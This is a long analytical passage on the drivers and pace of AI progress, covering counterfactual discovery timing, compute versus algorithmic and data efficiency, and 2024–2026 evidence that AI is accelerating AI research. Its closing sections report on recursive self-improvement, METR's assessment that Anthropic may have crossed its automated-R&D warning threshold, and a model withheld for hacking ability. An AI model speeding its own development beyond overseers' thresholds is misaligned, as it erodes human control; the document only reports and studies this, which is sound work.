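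The Swiss group had shown less than AlexNet did. One of the group's 2011 tests used images 32 pixels square in ten categories, while AlexNet sorted ordinary photographs into a thousand. But the group had the method and the chips, and it regularly entered contests. If Hinton's team had not entered the 2012 ImageNet contest, somebody else would probably have produced a similar result within a year or two.

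Without ImageNet as well, the delay would have been longer, perhaps two to four years. Companies such as Google had plenty of photographs and could afford to label them, but they had little reason to do so until somebody showed that it was worthwhile. The revival might instead have come through speech recognition, where neural networks were already overtaking older methods by 2011. But Hinton's students did much of the early work there too, so this route also depended partly on his group.

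Raina and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how much time the chips saved. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a tenfold speed-up saves six to seven years of waiting, and a seventyfold one saves about twelve. Google's use of 16,000 cores suggests that the richest laboratories would have paid to skip part of the wait, so a fair guess for them is perhaps five years. University groups might have waited the full time.

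The hardest case is a world in which everybody abandons neural networks in the 1990s. People invented backpropagation repeatedly, which suggests that somebody would have done so again. But its early inventors changed little because nobody could do much with it yet, so reinventing it would not by itself have restarted the field.

### What simultaneous discovery can show

Backpropagation is one of many discoveries that several people made independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, collected 148 cases of the same discovery or invention being made independently at about the same time. They concluded that once an invention's preconditions are in place, someone will inevitably make it. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need special explanation. Merton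 (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself for centuries.

A list of examples cannot show how common multiple invention is. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, by the writer Brian Potter, instead examines about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases, somebody else had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and in 72 of these, at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, and admits that some of his judgments will be wrong.

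In ordinary research, other teams are much less likely to make the same discovery. Clancy uses surveys and publication records in *How common is independent discovery?* to estimate that the chance of another team doing so during a typical scientific project is only 2 or 3 percent. But important problems attract more researchers. Among proteins whose structure biologists wanted to know, the most popular group drew almost 50 times as many attempts as the typical one.

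We can use these rates to estimate delays. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is *p* each year, the chance that nobody else has made it after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

| Chance per year | Years until the odds are even | Still missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 27 | 60% |
| 10% | 7 | 12% |
| 50% | 1 | one in a million |

Clancy concludes that the main lines of knowledge are less vulnerable to chance than the finer details. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Of the developments behind AlexNet, ImageNet fits that description best. Running neural networks on graphics chips fits it poorly, since at least four groups had tried it by 2011.

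Even Potter's high rate leaves a lot of room for chance, because every list leaves out the inventions that nobody made. Suppose the number of successful teams per possible invention follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events. If 38 percent of completed inventions had two or more successful teams, the average must be about 0.9 teams per possible invention, and about 41 percent of possible inventions had none in their time. Merton used the same kind of model. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, analysed over 40 million articles and found support for Merton's main argument but not for the Poisson pattern. In their data, a few discoveries have very many independent discoverers. With such an uneven distribution, the same 38 percent would normally imply even more missed inventions.

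Unpublished discoveries show more directly how long it takes for someone else to make the same discovery. The physicist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and others made them again without knowing of his work. *Classics in Historiography of Science* presents this as one of Merton's examples. Cavendish found the law of electric force in the early 1770s, about a dozen years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it. He found what is now Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. Neither discovery depended on Cavendish alone, but a gap of 46 years would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting AI.

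Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that a particular person was replaceable, given the tools and knowledge of the day, but it is no evidence that those tools had to arrive when they did. If cheap graphics chips had come ten years later, Hinton's group and Schmidhuber's would both have had to wait.

### The transformer

A recurrent network such as the LSTM processes a text one word at a time, which leaves most of a graphics chip idle. The transformer, which eight Google researchers introduced in June 2017, processes all the words of a training text at once. It relates them through attention, a calculation that, for each word, gives more weight to the words most relevant to it.

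Attention had several inventors. In September and October 2014, groups in Montreal, London and New York each published networks that look up stored information by its content. By 2016 others were using attention to relate the words within a single text. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, Facebook researchers published a translation system that combined attention with convolutions and used no recurrence. It beat Google's system of the time. Schmidhuber had described a related network in 1991, but it attracted few followers on the computers of the time. In 2021 he and two colleagues showed that this network was equivalent to a simplified form of attention.

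These groups read one another's papers, so they were less independent than Cavendish and Ohm. But they all had parallel chips and the same reason to get rid of recurrence. Without the Google paper, a comparable design would probably have appeared within one to three years. Facebook's system might have served in the meantime, and how much worse off the field would have been depends on how large the transformer's advantage is.

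### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1.

OpenAI had kept its method mostly secret and had hidden the model's full reasoning from users, apart from a few published examples. But it had announced that the ability came from reinforcement learning, and that results kept improving with more training and longer reasoning. DeepSeek and Moonshot then described similar methods, which rewarded a model mainly for correct final answers. Many researchers had expected to need something more elaborate, such as a second model to grade each step.

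OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its models. DeepSeek later said that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model might have included such text, but that it had collected them only up to July 2024, before any reasoning model was public. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, learned without worked examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning raised its score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 16 to 71 percent. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used.

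DeepSeek therefore seems to have developed R1's recipe largely independently, but o1 seems to have influenced its decision to invest in that recipe. Once o1 was out, every rival knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look, which made an expensive project much less risky. Press reports of a secret OpenAI reasoning project had also circulated since November 2023, so rumours may have influenced even DeepSeek's earlier work. The four months between o1 and R1 show how fast a capable company could follow, but they are a poor measure of how long the same advance would have taken without OpenAI.

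That wait was probably slightly longer than four months. Google DeepMind was already using reinforcement learning on mathematics, and in July 2024 its systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If five companies had each had a 20 percent chance per year of finding the method alone, there would have been an even chance that at least one found it within about seven and a half months. Because they shared ideas and doubts, six to eighteen months seems a safer range. Before o1, none of them had public proof that heavy spending on this kind of training would be worthwhile, and if a few had spent cautiously, the date could have moved towards the later end.

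## What the AI trend is made of: computing power, data and algorithms

Finding the transformer a few years later would have mattered a great deal if a few methods produced most of AI's progress, but much less if the transformer was one of hundreds of improvements. To find out which is true, researchers have tried to separate the progress due to more computing power from the progress due to using it more efficiently.

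Compute is the easier part to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, while training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold. The two figures overlap, because training a language model takes roughly

compute = 6 × *N* × *D*

Training compute, measured in FLOPs, depends on the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of tokens in the training text. A longer text therefore already counts as more compute.

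Efficiency is the part of AI progress that the measured inputs don't explain, much like productivity in the English economy. If a model matches last year's score with a third of last year's compute, efficiency has tripled. Researchers usually call this "algorithmic progress", but nobody observes it directly, so it also includes the effect of better-chosen training text.

### A scaling law that changes with time

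Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this remainder from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Each model had a score for predicting the words of Wikipedia articles or of an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data, and added a term for time:

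loss = (*A* / *N*^*a*) × e^(−*p* × *t*) + (*B* / *D*^*b*) × e^(−*q* × *t*).

Here *t* is the year, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents *a* and *b* set how much a bigger network and more training text lower the loss, and *p* and *q* set how fast the loss falls over time when neither changes. A year of better methods lowers the loss as much as multiplying the training text by e^(*q*/*b*). In the preferred fit, *q* was 0.036 and *b* was 0.040, so a year of better methods was equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much text. The gain from using parameters more efficiently was small. Overall, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months.

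The best-known result is a 22,000-fold gain, which Ho and colleagues gave for 2014 to 2023, though people often quote it for 2012 to 2023. It corresponds to about ten years of halvings at that rate. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over ten years implies a gain of between about 340-fold and about 100-million-fold.

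Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same years. On a logarithmic scale, that was about 58 percent of the combined growth in compute and efficiency. By another method, based on the fitted formula, compute's share was between 60 and 95 percent.

### Why the two are hard to separate

Compute has risen over time, so its effect on performance is hard to separate from the effect of other changes over the same period. If test scores rise by 4 points a year while compute rises tenfold, the estimated efficiency gain depends entirely on how many of those points come from the extra compute.

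| What ten times the compute is worth | Points left for better methods | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0 | none |
| 2 points | 2 | 10-fold |
| 1 point | 3 | 1,000-fold |

All three rows fit the trend equally well. We can tell which row is right only from models that depart from the trend, such as small recent ones or large old ones, but nobody trained very large language models in 2014.

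Even those models may mislead, because companies choose how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the formula gives every developer in a given year the same quality of methods. But some developers have better methods than others and can discover this in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train.

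If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data. The estimate of the exponent *b* is then too high, and the estimated efficiency gain is too low. The opposite happens if a developer with excellent methods can win with a modest training run while its rivals use scale to make up for worse methods. More data then seems to help less than it does, so the estimate of *b* is too low and the estimated efficiency gain is too high. In Whitfill's simulations with a true gain of 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and quality produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 percent.

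Nobody knows which correlation is closer to the truth, but experiments that hold the method fixed offer some evidence. They put *b* at about 0.37, about nine times Ho and colleagues' figure. If the experiments are right and nothing else in the fit changes, the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high, and the 22,000-fold gain shrinks to about threefold. Whitfill offered this only as a rough first estimate, since the studies differ in many ways. Ho and colleagues had attributed their low exponent to the range of model sizes in their data.

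In a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter reviewing the evidence, Anson Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because different methods produce similar estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first comes from training losses, the second is Amodei's guess and the third comes from the falling price of using models.

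A statistical fit can remove part of the bias by allowing for lasting differences between companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that methods shared across the field became about 7.5 times more efficient, with all of the gain between the first and second of their three periods. With so few periods this pattern could easily be noise, but it doesn't support a steady rate. Two models from the same company could also differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so allowing for company averages leaves much of Whitfill's problem unsolved.

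Mertens and colleagues attribute more than all of the improvement at the frontier to compute. They compare Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. This probably exaggerates the growth in frontier compute, because GPT-4 had come out four months before Llama 2 and was the better model. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's estimate. At fivefold a year, frontier compute would have grown only about 13-fold in those 19 months.

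### Undoing the improvements

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by setting the compute themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how many times as much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. This ratio is the newer component's compute-equivalent gain. Researchers call such experiments ablations.

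Most of the gains were small. Rescaling the numbers in each layer at an earlier step gave a 1.87-fold gain. A newer optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters after each error, gave 1.67-fold, and a better way of marking word order gave 1.44-fold. Changing the schedule for slowing the adjustments during training made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures, including one for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't suit the engine. Undoing four of the changes made since 2017 at the same time reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Josephson also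 reports a combined gain of about 3.5-fold from three changes, in a model with 165 million parameters.

None of this comes close to 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from scale-dependent innovations, methods whose advantage grows with the compute used. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and subtracted 1.9 from every loss to exclude the part that no model could remove. The remaining loss was proportional to compute^(−0.067) for the LSTM and compute^(−0.093) for the transformer, so the gap widens as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a mediocre loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If these trends hold up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, typical of notable models in 2023, even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

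The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided their compute between parameters and text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger network. With 100 times the compute, their rule gives a network about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally, tenfold each in this example, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule calls for about twenty. Above a certain size, the old rule becomes less efficient as models grow.

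| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore make up 88 percent of the logarithmic gain. This is the best evidence so far that a few discoveries account for much of AI's progress, although several groups were close to the transformer when it appeared. Small developers may have seen much less progress, because at 10¹⁶ FLOPs the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

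The 352-fold figure doesn't directly test Christiano's guess that an LSTM with continued small fixes would be only about threefold behind, because Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012 and left out later variants. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but they compared the transformer with a mixture of older and newer designs.

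### A very long extrapolation

The largest networks in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used around 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The 2023 estimate is for about 100,000 times as much compute, so a small error in the slopes becomes a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25 percent smaller or larger, without changing the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of their study gave 6,930-fold, a figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still used in October 2026.

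The comparison may also underrate the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers may gain more than LSTMs from longer passages, in which case the experiments understate their advantage.

The exact total is therefore very uncertain. The finding that a few changes dominate is more reliable, because it held for every variation in the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues tried. But it depends on which changes they included. They left out any gain from better data, and a factor of about 6.5 in Ho and colleagues' estimate remains unexplained.

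### Progress compared with what?

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. They assume that this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale. If developers use it every year, each time with 4.1 times the previous year's compute, its advantage over the ordinary transformer stays twofold. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, grows by 63 percent a year by their estimate. In the table, that advantage starts at 100-fold, an invented figure.

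| Year | Compute | Efficiency compared with an LSTM | Efficiency compared with an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 17 | 266-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 69 | 433-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 | 283 | 706-fold | 2-fold |

Both columns are correct. Nobody has invented anything in these four years, but an analyst who uses the LSTM as the baseline will report exponential algorithmic progress, because they are measuring how much worse the LSTM would have done with the larger budgets. An analyst who uses the ordinary transformer as the baseline will report no progress.

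The estimate of zero growth against the ordinary transformer may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, cites studies in which mixtures of experts gave a 7-fold gain in one case and a 20-fold gain in another, and both gains rose with compute. That would mean some growth against this baseline too, though it would still come from using more compute on an existing idea.

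Rare discoveries can therefore produce a smooth curve even without small improvements averaging out, because a single invention can keep adding to measured efficiency for years as long as compute grows steadily. Gundlach and colleagues could not check how smooth the resulting curve was, because they converted compute into dates by assuming it grew 4.1-fold every year. Their figures also imply a sizeable step when the transformer arrived, since a modern transformer would already have been about 77 times as efficient as their LSTM at 2017 levels of compute. Ho and colleagues did find faster progress after the start of 2017 than before it, and found no clear difference at the other dates they tried.

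### The case that progress is mostly data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the usual division leaves out the most important part, which is improvement in the data. He noted that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better, and he credited its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks used in tests. Early models were trained mostly on uncurated web pages, while newer ones are also trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, many of them generated by other models. He also noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenues of around $1 billion.

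Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute, and said he would bet heavily that the datasets made more difference. An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly that, using one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier filtered from a far larger share of the web. The experimenters trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

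At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, or 1.51-fold a year, and the newer recipe improved it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year. The two gains overlap, so changing both at once improved efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

The experimenters gave several reasons for caution. They tuned few settings, and a different choice of tests or datasets could change the figures substantially. The Pile, a dataset rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests draw on ordinary English prose. They also thought efficiency was the wrong measure of many model improvements, because much of that work went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Such work doesn't help small runs but may be indispensable for large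 ones.

Better data may also matter less for large models, because they can learn even from poor text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this by training models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text when trained for long enough. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could give better results than filtered text from about 10³⁰ FLOPs of training compute. That is at least several hundred times the compute used in the largest training runs so far, so filtering probably still helps today's largest models, but its advantage should be shrinking.

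### Two experiments with different starting points

A 12-fold gain from data is compatible with the finding that two changes in method account for almost all the improvement, because the experiments measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues started from the LSTM and kept the data fixed. The September experiment started with GPT-2 from 2019, which was already a transformer, so it excluded the largest gain from methods, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. It also used the best balance of parameters and text it could find for every combination, which removed the Chinchilla gain. That left only the smaller changes in method, which had modest effects in both experiments.

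They also measured success differently. Gundlach and colleagues used the loss on a fixed body of web text, which can miss the benefit of training data that resembles exam questions. The September experiment used exam questions, so its results include that benefit in full. Some of the data gain may therefore reflect a better match between training and testing, and the gain might be smaller on work that no test covers.

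The transformer probably explains most of the gain in efficiency since 2012, and better data probably explains more of the gain since 2019 than small changes to the training recipe do. The evidence for the second claim comes from a single set of small models. The two experiments behind these claims don't cover reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress after 2024.

Some of the progress credited to data also comes from uncounted compute. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, known as the teacher. Ho cites the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT looks about thirty times more efficient, but only because the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher in the first place.

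### If compute growth slowed

How far the line would bend depends on whether efficiency improves with time or with compute. The growth of "effective compute" is the growth of compute multiplied by the growth of efficiency. The table compares two extreme cases. In one, efficiency triples every year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, however much compute developers use. In the other, efficiency improves only because developers run existing methods at larger scale, as in the comparison with the LSTM.

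| Yearly growth of compute | Effective compute, if efficiency triples regardless | Effective compute, if efficiency depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 12.3-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| None | 3-fold | None |

If compute growth slowed to twofold a year, the first line would lose 29 percent of its slope on a logarithmic axis and the second would lose 51 percent. If compute stopped growing, the first would lose 56 percent and the second would be flat.

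The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculated that if every model from 2017 to 2025 had used 10¹⁸ FLOPs, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. But nearly all of that slower progress came from the switch to the transformer, which developers cannot make again. If compute were frozen today, progress in pre-training methods would have to come from small changes or another discovery as large as the transformer.

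Better data could keep AI improving for a while. The 12-fold gain came at a fixed amount of compute, so better filtering does not need larger training runs. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But most of the datasets in the September experiment were different selections from the same web pages, and the gains from selection are limited. Once those gains run out, developers need new text, new practice tasks or text written by models, and generating text with models takes compute.

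Slower compute growth would also make the next big method harder to find. A method that works best at large scale can look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so a laboratory that doesn't run a larger experiment might discard it. The method's advantage becomes more obvious as compute grows. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at 2026 scale, so the field could hardly have kept overlooking transformers.

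## Have AI systems left their earlier trend?

The experiments that separate the effects of compute, data and methods leave out reinforcement learning, which developers began to use much more heavily in 2024. Several measures of AI ability started rising faster at about the same time. Some evidence from 2026 suggests a second speed-up, which many researchers suspect AI itself is causing.

### The change in 2024

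Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon. Epoch built the other two itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. One of the eight used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

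A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line does, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its error on models from the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. Across three of the measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump above the others and then improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch could not determine an exact rate.

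The WeirdML data showed no change in trend, and a single straight line predicted them best. In that test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. But the data begin only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

Epoch AI estimates the two ECI slopes at 6 and 14 points a year, using scores up to September 2026. A few of the record-setting models are enough to roughly check these estimates.

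| First model | Last model | Gain in points | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 11.4 | 1.96 | 5.8 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 18.4 | 1.25 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 7.4 | 0.49 | 15.0 |

When the first reasoning models came out, Epoch's trend line for them stood 4.7 points above its line for other models. That jump was small, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, whereas AI Impacts ignored any jump equal to less than ten years of progress. The faster rate of progress that followed mattered more. By June 2026 the leading model was almost 19 points above where the old line would have been, and the initial jump explains only a quarter of that gap.

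The old slope is less certain than the new one because it depends so much on GPT-4's score. Epoch's 90 percent interval for that score runs from about 121 to 130, and the slope is roughly 9 points a year at the low end and 4 at the high end. Progress was also less even than a straight line suggests. In April 2024 the best model scored only 1.4 points more than GPT-4 had thirteen months earlier. Over the next eleven months the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 10 points, a rate of about 11 a year.

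That burst began before the first reasoning model appeared, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Epoch acknowledges that developers made several changes within a few months of each other. They were doing more reinforcement learning, letting models use more compute on each answer, and training them to write out their reasoning.

### Narrow tests, helpful tests and luck

Becker offers three other explanations for the apparent break in METR's time horizons. One is that the test tasks have come to resemble the training tasks, because evaluators and developers both need problems that a computer can check easily. If so, the progress is real but covers a shrinking part of what people do, and time horizons would rise more slowly on a more representative set of tasks.

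Another of Becker's explanations is that METR's harder tasks may favour AI. Some come with a scoring program that the model can run any number of times, and a machine can make far more use of that than a person can. The remaining explanation is luck, since there were only about twenty useful data points.

Luck has become a less likely explanation as the new trend has continued. The record-setting reasoning models gained almost exactly as much per year in the first half of 2026 as before. Helpful scoring programs might explain part of the change in time horizons, but they don't explain why the mathematics index sped up too. The resemblance between tests and training is the hardest explanation to dismiss. All three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, while the one that didn't uses conditions that developers had not trained their models much for.

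Becker expects that any speed-up from reinforcement learning would be uneven. Better pre-training improves nearly every skill, while reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills that a company pays to train. He suggests that the time horizon for general ability might double every six months, with extra progress in favoured fields. *METR Time Horizons* describes METR's 2026 estimates as growth of about tenfold a year, which means a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's older estimate. Over two years, the horizon would grow 16-fold if it doubled every six months and 100-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

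*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that the faster pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. While that share is small, a company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning without raising its total budget much. Once the share is large, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budget. The ECI scores up to June 2026 show no such slowdown, though scores for later models may.

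### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking to release to the general public. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI that also includes internal tests. In the model's system card, the document that describes its testing, the company reported that Mythos Preview had broken a steady trend on this index. The size of the change depended on where the new trend line began. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86-fold) if the line began at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28-fold) if it began at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

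This is the pattern that a jump would produce. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, and one model makes a one-time gain of six extra points. A line drawn to that model from two months earlier rises at 51 points a year, because the whole extra gain is spread over only two months. A line drawn from four and a half months earlier rises at 31. A lasting change of speed would have given similar slopes from both starting points, unless it began only in February. Six points is about five months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate.

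Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was back on the earlier trend line. If all the company's models had been improving faster, Opus 4.7 should have been above the line too. Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models, so its extra points may have come partly from size. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. After interviewing the people responsible, it said they had made the advances without significant help from AI, but it kept the details secret.

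Epoch's public scores do not include Mythos Preview, but they do include the models that followed it.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI score | Epoch's line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 159.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 |

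None of these is far from the line. Epoch used GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 to fit it, so their closeness is less impressive, but no model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August. If Mythos Preview had scored as high in April as Fable 5 did in June, it would have been three points above the line, or about eleven weeks ahead. Time horizons cannot give a better estimate of the jump, because METR's tasks that spring gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

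In the spring of 2026, the best reading of the evidence was that one company had made several months' worth of progress at once, and that the field's overall pace had not visibly changed.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

That reading became harder to defend in November. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

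Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

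Unreleased models are an important part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could still show a single step at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

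The two readings imply different forecasts. If Anthropic's old rate was 15 points a year and there was only a jump, next year's gain would still be 15 points. With dprkay's steeper slope it would be about 24, and with METR's about 29. In both of the faster readings Anthropic has sped up, and the main difference is how much of the past year's gain will be repeated.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible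 interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had given a lower public estimate in August, saying that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. A confidential version that METR read put the central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. An estimate this rough cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

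### How much faster would researchers have to be?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

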